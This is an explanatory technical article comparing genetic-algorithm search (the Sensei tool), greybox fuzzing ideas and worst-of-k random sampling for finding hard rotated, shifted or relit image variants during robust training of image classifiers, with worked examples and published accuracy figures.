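# Evolutionary and fuzzing search for hard input variants during neural network training

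## Background: worst-case training, fuzzing and genetic algorithms

A neural network can label a photograph of a traffic sign correctly and then mislabel the same photograph after a rotation of one degree. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) includes such a pair from a German collection of traffic-sign images. A camera on a moving car often tilts by a degree, so this error can happen without an attack. One remedy is to train the network on altered copies of its training images, especially the copies it currently handles worst. To search for those copies, some researchers have borrowed methods from software testing, where engineers use genetic algorithms and a technique called fuzzing to find inputs that break programs.

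### Ordinary training and worst-case training

Training sets a neural network's weights, its many adjustable numbers, using labelled examples. The loss is a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. A forward pass computes the network's output for one image and the loss from it. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and the training procedure shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one round through all the training images. Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per image per epoch, and testing an extra altered copy of an image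 takes one more forward pass.

In symbols, ordinary training looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(\theta,x,y)\,]$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $L$ for the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the distribution $D$ from which the labelled examples come. In practice the average runs over a finite training set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a second optimisation inside the average:

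$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the allowed set, the changes that the network should withstand, and $\delta$ is one change from it. A variant is an input with an allowed change applied. The inner maximisation finds the variant of each input with the highest loss under the current weights. The outer minimisation then chooses weights that make the average of those highest losses small. Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald, long before anyone applied them to neural networks.

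Suppose a photograph has three allowed variants, with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. Data augmentation, a common practice, replaces the photograph with a random variant in each epoch, which over many epochs reduces the mean loss, here 1.1. Worst-case training always uses the variant with the highest loss, 3.0.

The min-max form is attractive because a small inner maximum provides a guarantee. If even the worst allowed variant has a low loss, no allowed variant fools the network. But this guarantee holds only for the true maximum, and a practical search may find only a variant with a lower loss. A weak search therefore trains the network on variants that are too easy and makes the network look more robust than it is.

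The maximum also depends on $\theta$. Each update of the weights changes which variant is worst, so in every epoch the search must either start from scratch or start from the variants it found in the previous epoch. The second option, carry-over, helps only if the hard variants of one epoch are still fairly hard in the next. In the outer step, the training procedure replaces the original input with the variant that the search found and performs the usual forward and backward pass on it.

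### Two kinds of allowed set

In most early work on worst-case training, $S$ contained small changes to every pixel. In the version that Mądry and colleagues study, each pixel value can change independently by up to a fixed small amount. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the CIFAR-10 dataset, has 3,072 such values. Trying only two settings for each would produce $2^{3072}$ variants, which is too many to enumerate.

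Rotations and shifts need far fewer numbers. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, describe each variant with three: a horizontal shift $\delta u$, a vertical shift $\delta v$ and an angle $\varphi$. Such a list of numbers is a transformation vector. With the centre of the image as the origin, it moves the pixel at $(u,v)$ to

$$\begin{bmatrix}u'\\v'\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}\cos\varphi&-\sin\varphi\\ \sin\varphi&\cos\varphi\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}\delta u\\ \delta v\end{bmatrix}$$

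Rotating an image by 30 degrees and shifting it three pixels horizontally moves a pixel from (10, 0), measured from the centre, to about (11.7, 5). That point lies between pixels, so the software interpolates. It also fills the corners that the rotation leaves empty with black. Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly 10 per cent of the image size. They can test a full grid of combinations, with five values each for the horizontal and vertical shift and 31 for the angle, which makes 775 variants per image.

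Gao and colleagues lengthen the vector. Besides rotation and shifts they allow shearing (a factor between −0.1 and 0.1), zooming (0.9 to 1.1), a brightness change of up to 32 units per pixel and a contrast factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Each entry $\rho_i$ of the vector $\rho$ sets the strength of one transformation $t_i$, and the software applies them in sequence, each to the result of the one before:

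$$x' = t_k(\rho_k,\ \ldots\ t_2(\rho_2,\ t_1(\rho_1,x))\ldots)$$

The inner maximisation then runs over $\rho$ instead of over pixel changes. A search stores and alters only the vector and renders each candidate from the original image, so distortions do not accumulate between steps. The vector is still short, but the grid grows quickly with each added parameter. Adding shear, zoom, brightness and contrast at five values each to the grid of 775 would give 484,375 variants per image. At that size, a more efficient search starts to look worthwhile.

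Neither set contains the other. A slight rotation looks harmless to a person but can change many pixel values by a lot, which puts it far outside the set of small pixel changes. Engstrom and colleagues found that robustness to one kind of change does not bring robustness to the other, so calling a network "robust" means little without naming the set of changes.

The method assumes that every variant keeps the label of its original, but no program checks that a sheared and darkened stop sign is still recognisable as one. Software testers call this the oracle problem, because a test is useful only if there is a way to determine the right output. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, call it particularly pernicious for learned systems, since people build those to answer questions whose answers they do not already have. Engstrom and colleagues concede that a rigorous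 definition of visual similarity would require a formal account of human perception. Like Gao and colleagues, they instead rely on narrow ranges of change, which are a matter of judgement for each collection of images. Gao and colleagues, for example, left their face photographs, labelled by age and gender, out of the tests with colour changes because faces are too sensitive to them.

The assumption that variants keep their correct label matters more as the search gets better. If the ranges are too wide, variants that no longer match their label will tend to be among those with the highest loss. Random sampling selects them occasionally, but a search for high loss will find them and train the network on them.

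### The greybox fuzzing loop

Fuzzing tests programs with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Ichikawa (2026), in *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing*, dates the word to a 1990 study by Miller and colleagues, who had noticed that line noise on remote connections crashed programs. They fed random characters to 88 UNIX utilities, and between 25 and 33 per cent of the programs they tested crashed or hung.

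Random inputs seldom get deep into a program. In Ichikawa's example, a branch runs only when a 32-bit number equals one particular value, so each random try has a one in $2^{32}$ chance of reaching it. Blackbox fuzzing records only whether the program crashed, so inputs that miss the branch can't guide later tries. Greybox fuzzing adds light instrumentation that records which parts of the program each input reached. If inputs can get closer to a branch in steps, the fuzzer can save an input that got one step further and build on it.

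1. Choose a seed, meaning a saved input, from the queue.
2. Assign it energy, which is the number of new inputs to make from it.
3. Mutate the seed, for instance by flipping bits or inserting bytes.
4. Run the program on the mutated input and record what happens.
5. If the program crashes, file the input as a finding. If it does not crash but the run was interesting, usually because it reached new code, add the input to the queue as a new seed.
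6. Repeat until the energy runs out, then choose another seed.

A fuzzer assigns each seed an energy, which determines how many new inputs it generates from that seed. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), the best-known greybox fuzzer, gives more energy to seeds that are small, run fast and were found late in the search, according to *Smart Greybox Fuzzing* (2018). AFLFast, a successor, favours seeds that exercise rarely used paths.

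The guidance can make a large difference. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a document on AFL's design that carries a warning about its age, compares AFL with blind fuzzing on the GNU program patch, starting from a dummy text file. Over a comparable number of executions, blind fuzzing reached 265 distinct transitions between blocks of code, and AFL reached 2,597. The comparison covers only one program and was run by the tool's own developer. Partial progress is also easy to see in this case, and a neural network may not offer equally useful hints. Code coverage is nearly useless for networks, because an ordinary image classifier runs almost the same instructions on every image. A fuzzer for networks needs another signal, and the loss is the obvious one. It takes a forward pass to compute, and it rises as the network gets closer to a mistake, whereas a crash comes without warning.

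### The genetic algorithm loop

A genetic algorithm is a search method that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and scores each one with a fitness function. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general loop. The algorithm creates an initial population, often at random, then selects parents, with fitter candidates more likely to be chosen, and produces offspring from them. It picks the survivors from parents and offspring together, again by fitness, and repeats the cycle until a stopping rule applies. Because the algorithm needs fitness values but no gradient, it also works on systems where only the outputs can be observed.

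Offspring are produced by mutation, which changes one part of a candidate at random, or by crossover, which joins parts of two parents. If the parents are the transformation vectors (rotation 12°, shift 2, brightness −10) and (rotation −5°, shift −3, brightness 20), a mutation might change the first parent's shift from 2 to −1. A crossover that cuts after the first entry gives (rotation 12°, shift −3, brightness 20). Crossover helps if the child keeps what made each parent hard. If the 12° rotation was hard only in combination with the first parent's darker image, the child may not be hard, because it takes its brightness from the second parent.

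The two loops resemble each other closely, and the developers of American Fuzzy Lop themselves describe its core as an "instrumentation-guided genetic algorithm". The terms line up like this:

| Greybox fuzzing | Genetic algorithm | Search for hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Parent | A transformation vector already held for an image |
| Queue of seeds | Population | All the vectors held for that image |
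| Energy | Number of offspring per parent | Number of new vectors made from one vector |
| Mutation | Mutation | Changing one entry |
| Splicing two inputs | Crossover | Joining parts of two vectors |
| Running the program | Evaluating fitness | A forward pass |
| Test for "interesting" | Selection of survivors | Comparing losses |

Some tools combine fuzzing with genetic algorithms. The fuzzer in *Grey-Box Fuzzing in Constrained Ultra-Large Systems* (2025) generates children from each seed in proportion to the seed's code coverage, and also crosses every pair of its top seeds.

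The match is loosest in the last row of the table. A genetic algorithm typically keeps a population of fixed size, in which fitter candidates replace weaker ones. AFL keeps whatever is new and adds it to its older finds without automatically replacing them. AFL++'s document contrasts AFL's approach with greedier genetic fuzzers that evolved a single test case towards maximum coverage, and reports that the greedy method did hardly better than blind fuzzing in its tests. The methods differ because a tester wants to find many distinct bugs in a program that doesn't change, while the inner maximisation is meant to find the one worst variant of each image for a network that keeps changing. Ranking by loss suits the second aim, but if all the vectors in a population become nearly identical, they are of little further use once the network learns to handle them.

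AFL++'s *Changelog* records that this successor to AFL turns splicing, a form of crossover, off by default because research had shown it to be counterproductive. The fuzzer turns it back on after two cycles without a find. The research on splicing concerns files and may not hold for a search over vectors of rotations and shifts, but it is a reason to test crossover on its own in such a search.

### Robust accuracy

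Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly. Gao and colleagues, following Engstrom and colleagues, define robust accuracy more strictly, as the share of test images for which the network correctly classifies every variant in a chosen set.

The gap between the two measures can be very large. Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid attack, which tries every point of the grid, on normally trained networks. Accuracy fell from 99 to 26 per cent on handwritten digits, from 93 to 3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 76 to 31 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

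Adding variants to the test can never raise robust accuracy, because an image counts as correct only if the network classifies every variant correctly. If each variant had an independent 1 per cent chance of fooling the network, an image would survive a hundred variants only 37 per cent of the time. Real failures cluster on certain images and angles, so accuracy falls more slowly, at a rate that depends on where the new variants come from. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), a grid of 7,500 points over three spatial parameters lowered accuracy only slightly more than a coarser grid did, presumably because neighbouring points on a dense grid fail together. New kinds of transformation lower accuracy more. Gao and colleagues tested thirteen networks with three transformations and with six. When trained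 on random variants, the networks averaged about 65 per cent robust accuracy with three transformations and 44 per cent with six. Gao and colleagues note that part of this drop comes from variants that look less like the originals.

Robust accuracy depends on which variants were tested, so two figures are comparable only if they used the same variants. It is also an upper limit on the accuracy over all possible variants, since an untested one may still fool the network.

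### Four approaches to the search

Genetic search during training, as in Gao and colleagues' tool Sensei, carries a population of transformation vectors for each training image from one epoch to the next. Random sampling draws new variants in every epoch, and its worst-of-k form trains on whichever of the k draws has the highest loss. Gradient-based adversarial training uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that increases the loss while keeping it within the allowed set. Test-and-retrain methods search for failures after the model has been trained, sometimes guided by neuron coverage (the share of neurons that the tests activate above a threshold), and then train the model further on the failures found.

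## The case for genetic search inside training

Gao and colleagues take their argument from automated program repair. A repair tool receives a faulty program and a set of tests, and searches for a code change that makes every test pass. The tests are an incomplete specification because they give the right output for only a few inputs. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests check that it returns 3 for (1, 3) and 5 for (2, 5). A repair that always returns the second number passes both tests but gets (4, 1) wrong. This is over-fitting, and repair researchers have reduced it by generating more tests, some of them with greybox fuzzers such as AFL.

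Labelled photographs leave the same kind of gap. A labelled photograph of an upright stop sign does not specify what the network should answer when the sign is tilted by ten degrees. Gao and colleagues describe a network as layers of program statements connected by a matrix of parameters, and they compare training to synthesising a program from examples. They reason that if generated tests improve repaired programs, generated variants might improve networks. They consider natural changes, such as a different camera angle or different light, and leave aside attackers who alter chosen pixels.

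The analogy is a reason to add variants, but it doesn't determine which ones to add. A fuzzer favours inputs that reach new code, whereas Sensei favours the variant with the highest loss, following the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues. The choice of variant matters a lot because Sensei can't accumulate tests as a repair tool can. It keeps the training set at its original size and, in each epoch, either replaces an image with one variant or leaves it unchanged.

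A genetic algorithm usually needs many generations to find good candidates. Running thirty generations of ten candidates would take 300 forward passes per image, and the network would have changed by the next epoch. Because training returns to every image once per epoch, Sensei runs only one generation per visit and starts the next visit from the result. With ten candidates, this takes ten extra forward passes per image per epoch, as many as worst-of-10, and a training run of 30 epochs still gives each image 29 generations. How well this works depends on how useful the result from one epoch is as a starting point for the next.

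### How Sensei works

The full procedure runs as follows.

1. Train the network for one epoch on the original images.
2. Give each image its own population of random transformation vectors.
3. At the next epoch, make new vectors, called children, from each population by crossover and mutation, until there are as many children as the chosen population size.
4. Render each child from the original image, run it through the network and take its loss as its fitness.
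5. Put the child with the highest loss in the image's place in the training set, with the image's label.
6. Keep the children with the highest losses as the new population and discard the parents.
7. Train for one epoch on the resulting set, then go back to step 3.

Gao and colleagues point out that other scores could serve as fitness, including neuron coverage, so long as they are quick to compute.

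Sensei's vectors use the six transformations already mentioned. The smaller of the two sets in the experiments contains three of these, rotation, translation and shear.

| Transformation | Allowed range | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −30 to 30 degrees | Turns it |
| Translation | −10 to 10 per cent of image size | Shifts it horizontally or vertically |
| Shear | factor −0.1 to 0.1 | Slants it horizontally |
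| Zoom | factor 0.9 to 1.1 | Shrinks or enlarges it |
| Brightness | −32 to 32 | Adds the same amount to every pixel |
| Contrast | factor 0.8 to 1.2 | Multiplies the colour values |

The geometric transformations imitate camera movement, and the colour transformations imitate changes in lighting. Gao and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but the procedure doesn't require images. *Training Time Reduction in Automatic Data Augmentation* (Saha, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a patent application from the same group, also lists variants of speech recordings, made by changing the speed or tempo or by adding background noise.

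For crossover, Sensei picks two parents at random and draws a cutting point $r$ between 1 and the length of the vector. The child takes entries 1 to $r$ from one parent and the remaining entries from the other. The paper's example crosses (rotation 1, translation 2, shear −0.15) with (rotation −1, translation −3, shear 0.1) at $r=2$, but wrongly gives the child as (1, −3, 0.1), which is the result for $r=1$. The correct child is (1, 2, 0.1). The shear of −0.15 is also outside the allowed range, so the first parent could not have been in Sensei's population.

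For mutation, Sensei picks one parent and randomly changes the strength of one transformation. Gao and colleagues don't specify whether the new value comes from the whole range or from close to the old value. Small changes would search near a vector that was already hard, whereas drawing from the whole range is closer to random sampling with the other entries held fixed. A crossover probability determines whether crossover or mutation makes each child. The paper's sensitivity tests vary the population size, the fitness function and the settings for skipping images, but not this probability, so they don't show whether crossover helps.

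A validity check then rejects any child with an entry outside its range, and Sensei generates a replacement. Crossover only recombines entries that already passed, so only mutation can produce a child that fails. The check can't detect a variant that no longer matches its label.

Sensei applies every vector to the original image, but the pseudocode overwrites each image in the training set with its hardest child. An implementation therefore has to store the originals separately.

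The search depends on how many children survive in step 6, which the paper does not specify. The pseudocode has only a function that selects from the children. Gao and colleagues write of passing on the "best set", but elsewhere they describe the single worst variant as the seed for the next epoch. If only one vector survives, crossover is pointless, because both parents are the same. If all the children survive, their losses have no influence on later generations, because Sensei picks parents at random from the population. Crossover and selection both have an effect only if the number is somewhere in between. The number is set in the code, which Gao and colleagues have released.

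### One image over four epochs

The following example uses invented numbers. The image is a 32-by-32-pixel traffic sign, and each vector has three entries: rotation in degrees, horizontal shift in pixels and brightness. The population size is four, and two children survive each epoch.

In epoch 1 the network trains on the original sign. Sensei also creates four random vectors:

- A: (20, 1, −15)
- B: (−8, −3, 10)
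- C: (5, 2, 25)
- D: (−24, 0, −5)

It doesn't score them. The first losses in the search are those of their children.

| Epoch | Child | How Sensei makes it | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | E (20, −3, 10) | Crossover of A and B, cut after the first entry | 1.9 | Used in training, survives |
| 2 | F (−8, −3, −20) | Mutation of B's brightness | 1.2 | Survives |
| 2 | G (−24, 0, 25) | Crossover of D and C, cut after the second entry | 0.7 | Dropped |
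| 2 | H (14, 2, 25) | Mutation of C's rotation | 0.4 | Dropped |
| 3 | I (20, −3, −20) | Crossover of E and F, cut after the first entry | 1.6 | Used in training, survives |
| 3 | J (27, −3, 10) | Mutation of E's rotation | 1.3 | Survives |
| 3 | K (−21, −3, −20) | Mutation of F's rotation | 1.1 | Dropped |
| 3 | L (20, 3, 10) | Mutation of E's shift | 0.3 | Dropped |
| 4 | M (−26, −3, −20) | Mutation of I's rotation | 0.9 | Used in training, survives |
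| 4 | N (27, −3, −20) | Crossover of J and I, cut after the first entry | 0.6 | Survives |
| 4 | O (20, −3, −30) | Mutation of I's brightness | 0.5 | Dropped |
| 4 | P (11, −3, 10) | Mutation of J's rotation | 0.2 | Dropped |

In epoch 2 the search is hardly better than random sampling, because the parents are random and recombining random vectors gives another random vector. The parents are selected by their losses only from epoch 3 onward. The search then has an advantage over random sampling, as three of the four children in epoch 3 have a loss above 1.

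The highest loss falls from 1.9 to 0.9 over the three generations. But the search may have missed variants of this sign that the network still handles badly, because every survivor since epoch 2 has had a shift of −3. Suppose the vector (−15, 3, 30), which the search never tried, has a loss of 2.4. Crossover can't produce a shift of 3 from parents that all have −3. Mutation did produce one in epoch 3, in child L, but with the wrong rotation, so L had a low loss and Sensei dropped it. The network would go on training on variants with a loss of 0.9 or less while a much harder one remained in the allowed set.

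### Carrying the population from one epoch to the next

Each loss in the table was measured on the network as it was at that point in training. Child E had a loss of 1.9 in epoch 2, and the network then trained on E, so E's loss in epoch 3 may be only 0.8. If Sensei had reused E's old score, E would have beaten I, which had a current score of 1.6, and the network would have trained that epoch on a variant it had largely learned.

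Sensei avoids this by comparing only the new children, which are all scored on the current network. Evolutionary algorithm researchers call this comma selection, as opposed to plus selection, in which parents compete with their children for survival. Comma selection is common when fitness changes over time, because no candidate is kept on the basis of an outdated score.

The drawback is that Sensei can lose a vector that is still hard. J had a loss of 1.3 in epoch 3, but the network trained on I. Suppose J's loss is still 1.2 in epoch 4, higher than that of any child. Sensei trains on M, whose loss is 0.9, because J is now a parent and Sensei doesn't score it again. Re-scoring the two parents would take two more forward passes, or none if they replaced two children. *Data augmentation in training deep neural network (DNN) based on genetic model* (Saha, Gao and Prasad, 2022), a patent on the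 genetic search, says the population may include the seed image alongside its transformed copies. If the seed is last epoch's variant, one parent would be scored again and could be chosen for training.

Crossover can also return a parent to the population unchanged. When the cutting point equals the length of the vector, the child takes every entry from one parent, and Sensei scores this exact copy on the current network. With six entries and a uniformly drawn cutting point, this happens in one crossover out of six. If half of ten children came from crossover, a population would get on average a little less than one copy of a randomly chosen parent per epoch.

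How much the previous epoch's vectors are worth depends on how far the losses have moved. Write $\ell_t(\rho)$ for the loss of vector $\rho$ on one image in epoch $t$, and $\rho_t$ for the vector with the highest loss in that epoch. Suppose no vector's loss changes by more than $\varepsilon$ from one epoch to the next. Then

$$\ell_t(\rho_{t-1})\ \ge\ \ell_{t-1}(\rho_{t-1})-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \ell_{t-1}(\rho_t)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \ell_t(\rho_t)-2\varepsilon$$

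The outer steps use the limit on change, and the middle step holds because $\rho_{t-1}$ had the highest loss in epoch $t-1$, so the old worst vector's loss is within $2\varepsilon$ of the new maximum. If the maximum is 2.0 and losses move by at most 0.1, the old vector still has a loss of at least 1.8, which a random draw may rarely match. If losses can move by 1.0, the lower bound falls to 0 and is no longer useful.

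In worst-case training, the largest drop is likely to be at $\rho_{t-1}$, since the network has just trained on it. Its neighbours tend to get easier too. The better the network generalises from one variant to similar ones, the less there is to gain from searching near the last variant found. This differs from most problems with a moving optimum, where the optimum moves for reasons unrelated to the search.

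Carry-over should still help when a weakness takes many epochs to remove. A network may handle all strong clockwise rotations badly, so that 27 degrees stays hard after training on 20 degrees, as in epoch 3 of the example. Small updates also help, and many training schedules make updates smaller towards the end. Long transformation vectors favour carry-over too, because ten random draws seldom hit a hard combination of six settings, while a population can keep part of one. Training also has to return to each image often enough. Five epochs would allow four generations, the first of them bred from random parents.

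The search goes wrong when training has just removed the weakness the population had gathered around, or when the vectors have become too similar, like those with a shift of −3. Worst-of-k avoids both problems because it draws from the whole range in every epoch.

Mutation is Sensei's only source of new values, and in a small population it supplies few. If five of ten children come from mutation and each changes one of six transformations, each transformation gets a new value less than once per epoch on average. When a hard variant requires two new values together, as in the example, the vector with only one of them must also have a high enough loss to survive.

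Research on genetic algorithms for changing problems, often called evolutionary dynamic optimisation, offers several standard remedies. Random immigrants are new random candidates that replace part of the population in every generation. Hypermutation temporarily raises the mutation rate after the problem changes. A memory stores earlier good candidates in case the optimum returns to them, which could suit networks that forget what they learned some epochs ago. Sensei's pseudocode contains none of the three. Random immigrants look like the easiest to add, because seven children and three random vectors take the same ten forward passes as ten children. They would also prevent any transformation from staying at one value for long. Many studies of changing problems give the algorithm several generations between changes, but Sensei has only one, so it has little time to recover from a poor start.

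There is a further delay inside each epoch, because the pseudocode searches for variants of all the images before training on any of them. The last images in an epoch therefore get variants that were hardest for the network as it was almost one epoch earlier. Gao and colleagues implemented the search as a data generator, which takes the current model and supplies variants "at each step". If a step is a small batch of images, the scores are much more recent than they would be under the pseudocode.

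As evidence that the search works, Gao and colleagues plot the training loss under random augmentation, worst-of-10 and Sensei for a traffic-sign network and a CIFAR-10 network. Sensei and worst-of-10 start with about the same loss, and Sensei's then becomes higher, as expected if the first generation is close to random and later ones benefit from carry-over. But each curve comes from a separate network trained on its own method's variants, so a gap between the curves reflects both how hard the variants are and how much each network has learned. A cleaner test would pause training at some epoch, run all the searches on the same network and compare the highest losses they find.

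The final accuracies are also encouraging. Sensei's networks were more robust than those trained with worst-of-10 in all fifteen cases. In an industrial case study, *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, genetic augmentation of images of graphical user interfaces beat two random methods. Neither result isolates the genetic part of the method. Worst-of-10 keeps nothing between epochs, so a comparison with it can't separate the value of memory from that of crossover and mutation. A useful control would keep the last epoch's worst vector and score it again alongside nine random ones. If that did as well as Sensei, memory alone would be enough to explain Sensei's advantage over worst-of-10.

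### Skipping images that the network already handles

Even ten forward passes per image are wasted if the network gets every variant right with near certainty. Gao and colleagues therefore built a second version, Sensei-SA, where SA stands for selective augmentation. It stops searching for variants of an image while the network appears robust around it. They define robustness around an image in two ways:

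- Under the classification-based test, the network must label the image and all its allowed variants correctly.
- Under the loss-based test, the loss of the image and of every allowed variant must be no higher than a threshold.

Sensei-SA can't try every allowed variant of an image, so it uses the image's current population. Since the hardest child always survives, the highest loss in the population is the highest loss of the whole generation, and the loss-based test adds almost no computation beyond the search.

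The main experiments use a loss threshold of 0.001. With cross-entropy loss, this means a probability of about 99.9 per cent for the correct label, even on the hardest variant found. The classification-based test is much easier to pass, because with ten classes a network can label a variant correctly while giving the right class a probability of only 40 per cent, a loss of about 0.9. The stricter loss-based test led to higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaging 69 per cent compared with 49 per cent for the classification-based test. It also did better on the other four image collections.

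One sentence in the paper reverses the rule for resuming augmentation. It says that Sensei-SA leaves a robust image alone until the network misclassifies it or its loss is "less than loss threshold", but the paper's own definition counts a low loss as robust. The threshold experiment fits the definition. When Gao and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.1, training time fell, as it should if more images qualify for skipping. Robust accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network also fell, from about 68 to about 52 per cent. The patent application by Saha and colleagues confirms that an image is robust if the maximum loss among its variants is below the threshold, and that the method otherwise augments it. Their numerical example defines loss as 100 per cent minus the network's confidence in the right class. A confidence of 84 per cent gives a loss of 16 per cent, which is above the example's threshold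 of 15 per cent, so the image is not robust.

The application also relaxes the classification-based test by counting correctly classified variants instead of requiring all of them to be correct. An image with 87 correct variants out of 100 passes a threshold of 85, but would fail under robust accuracy.

The two documents differ on what happens after an image passes. In the paper's pseudocode, Sensei-SA checks a skipped image again in every epoch, but it checks only the version in the training set. If that check fails, augmentation resumes in the next epoch. Saha and colleagues suspend all checks for a set number of epochs. An image that passes in the fourth epoch might go unchecked for the following five, after which the method generates several variants and tests the network on them. The paper's scheme detects a problem sooner if the stored version becomes hard, but can miss one entirely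 if the network no longer handles a different variant well.

It is also unclear which version of a skipped image the network trains on. The pseudocode has already overwritten the original with its hardest child and doesn't restore it, so that child would stay in the training set until the skipping ends. In the patent application, however, the network trains on skipped images without augmentation. This affects how soon the search resumes, because a check on the last hard variant is stricter than a check on the original image.

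Skipping makes the problems of carry-over worse. After an image has been skipped for twenty epochs, its population contains vectors that were hard for the network twenty epochs earlier, and a random restart may then work better. If the vectors in a population have become too similar, the search may also find only easy variants, miss harder ones, and wrongly treat the image as robust. The strict threshold reduces this risk by requiring a very low loss on every variant tried, but it also means fewer images qualify. Sensei-SA trained faster than worst-of-10 on four of the five collections. The exception was the collection of faces, where very few images ever passed the test because, as Gao and colleagues explain, predicting age is so hard.

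## The case for random sampling

Worst-of-k trains on the hardest of k random variants of each image, so it needs no population, crossover or mutation. Its proponents argue that a few random variants provide most of the benefit of a more elaborate search. Much of the evidence comes from Engstrom and colleagues, who used random draws first to attack trained networks and then to train new ones.

### Ten random draws against 200 gradient steps

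Engstrom and colleagues searched rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10 per cent of the image size (three pixels on CIFAR-10) in three ways. Their gradient attack is a form of PGD that adjusts the angle and the two shifts instead of the pixels. Rotation and interpolation are differentiable, so the attack can compute how small changes in these three numbers affect the loss. It starts from random values and takes 200 steps to increase the loss, with a step size of 1 per cent of each parameter's range. Worst-of-10 tries ten random transformations, and the grid attack tries all 775 points on a grid of angles and shifts.

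The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The augmented networks had trained on random variants from the same range.

| Network | Unchanged images | One random variant | 200 gradient steps | Worst-of-10 | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, standard | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
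| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.02 | 90.92 | 85.92 | 79.92 | 58.90 |
| ImageNet, augmented | 65.96 | 68.60 | 66.05 | 50.62 | 32.90 |

On the standard CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy no more than a single random variant did. On the standard ImageNet network, they lowered it only slightly more, to 63.12 per cent rather than 63.39. Using the worst of ten random variants lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20.13 per cent, and this worst-of-10 attack was stronger than the gradient attack on all five networks. It also requires only the network's outputs, whereas the gradient attack requires the weights.

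The grid was much stronger than either, so ten random draws are far from an exhaustive search. The grid is strong partly because it combines rotations with shifts. The standard CIFAR-10 network still classified 66.17 per cent of images correctly under a grid of shifts alone and 24.71 per cent under a grid of rotations alone, but only 2.80 per cent under a grid of both. Each random draw also tests a combination, because it changes the angle and both shifts at once.

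### Why the gradient attack stalls

Following the gradient uphill reliably leads to the highest point only if the surface has no lower peaks to stop at, as with a concave function. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of several images against the angle of rotation and the horizontal shift, and found surfaces with many such peaks. The surfaces for handwritten digits had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. They also marked the angles at which ImageNet networks misclassified each of 50 images. These angles were not contiguous, so a network might fail at one angle, classify the image correctly at a slightly larger one, and fail again further on.

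Suppose the loss on an image has a low peak of 0.4 at an angle of 8 degrees and a high peak of 3 at 23 degrees. A gradient attack that starts at 5 degrees climbs to 8 and stops. If the high peak is six degrees wide, it takes up a tenth of the range from −30 to 30 degrees, so at least one of ten random angles will land on it 65 per cent of the time.

Peaks cause less trouble when the attack can change every pixel, because the peaks that gradient attacks then reach tend to have similar losses. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the small number of parameters makes low peaks such an obstacle. That seems plausible, since a search with three directions to choose from is more likely to run out of ways to go up than one with thousands.

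A rugged surface also hampers genetic search, which relies on the neighbours and recombinations of a hard vector being hard too. The success of random draws depends only on how much of the allowed range the peaks cover, not on how they are arranged.

### How often ten draws find a failure

If a share $q$ of an image's variants fools the network, one random draw misses them with probability $1-q$, and $k$ independent draws all miss them with probability $(1-q)^k$. Worst-of-k therefore finds at least one with probability

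$$1-(1-q)^k$$

| Share of variants that fool the network | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |

The formula does not include the number of transformations, so ten draws have the same chance of success with six parameters as with three if $q$ stays the same, whereas a grid grows with every added parameter. But $q$ often falls as parameters are added. If a failure requires each of three parameters to lie in one particular fifth of its range, $q$ is 0.8 per cent and ten draws have about an 8 per cent chance of finding it. With six such parameters, the chance is below 0.1 per cent.

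Engstrom and colleagues counted how many grid points fooled the model for each image. For most images only a small number did, but for a significant fraction of images at least 20 per cent did. Ten random draws will nearly always expose an image with that many fooling points, but will often miss an image with only a few.

Training makes the remaining failures rarer, so ten random draws become a weaker search as the network improves. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, worst-of-10 lowered accuracy by 72 points and the grid by 90, so ten draws found a failure for about four in five of the images that had one on the grid. On the augmented network the drops were 10 and 31 points, or about one in three. If all the vulnerable images had the same $q$, these figures would correspond to a $q$ of about 15 per cent before augmentation and 4 per cent after it. The value of $q$ varies a great deal between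 images, but the direction of the change is clear. A developer who tested the augmented network with worst-of-10 alone would report 79.92 per cent robust accuracy instead of the grid's 58.90.

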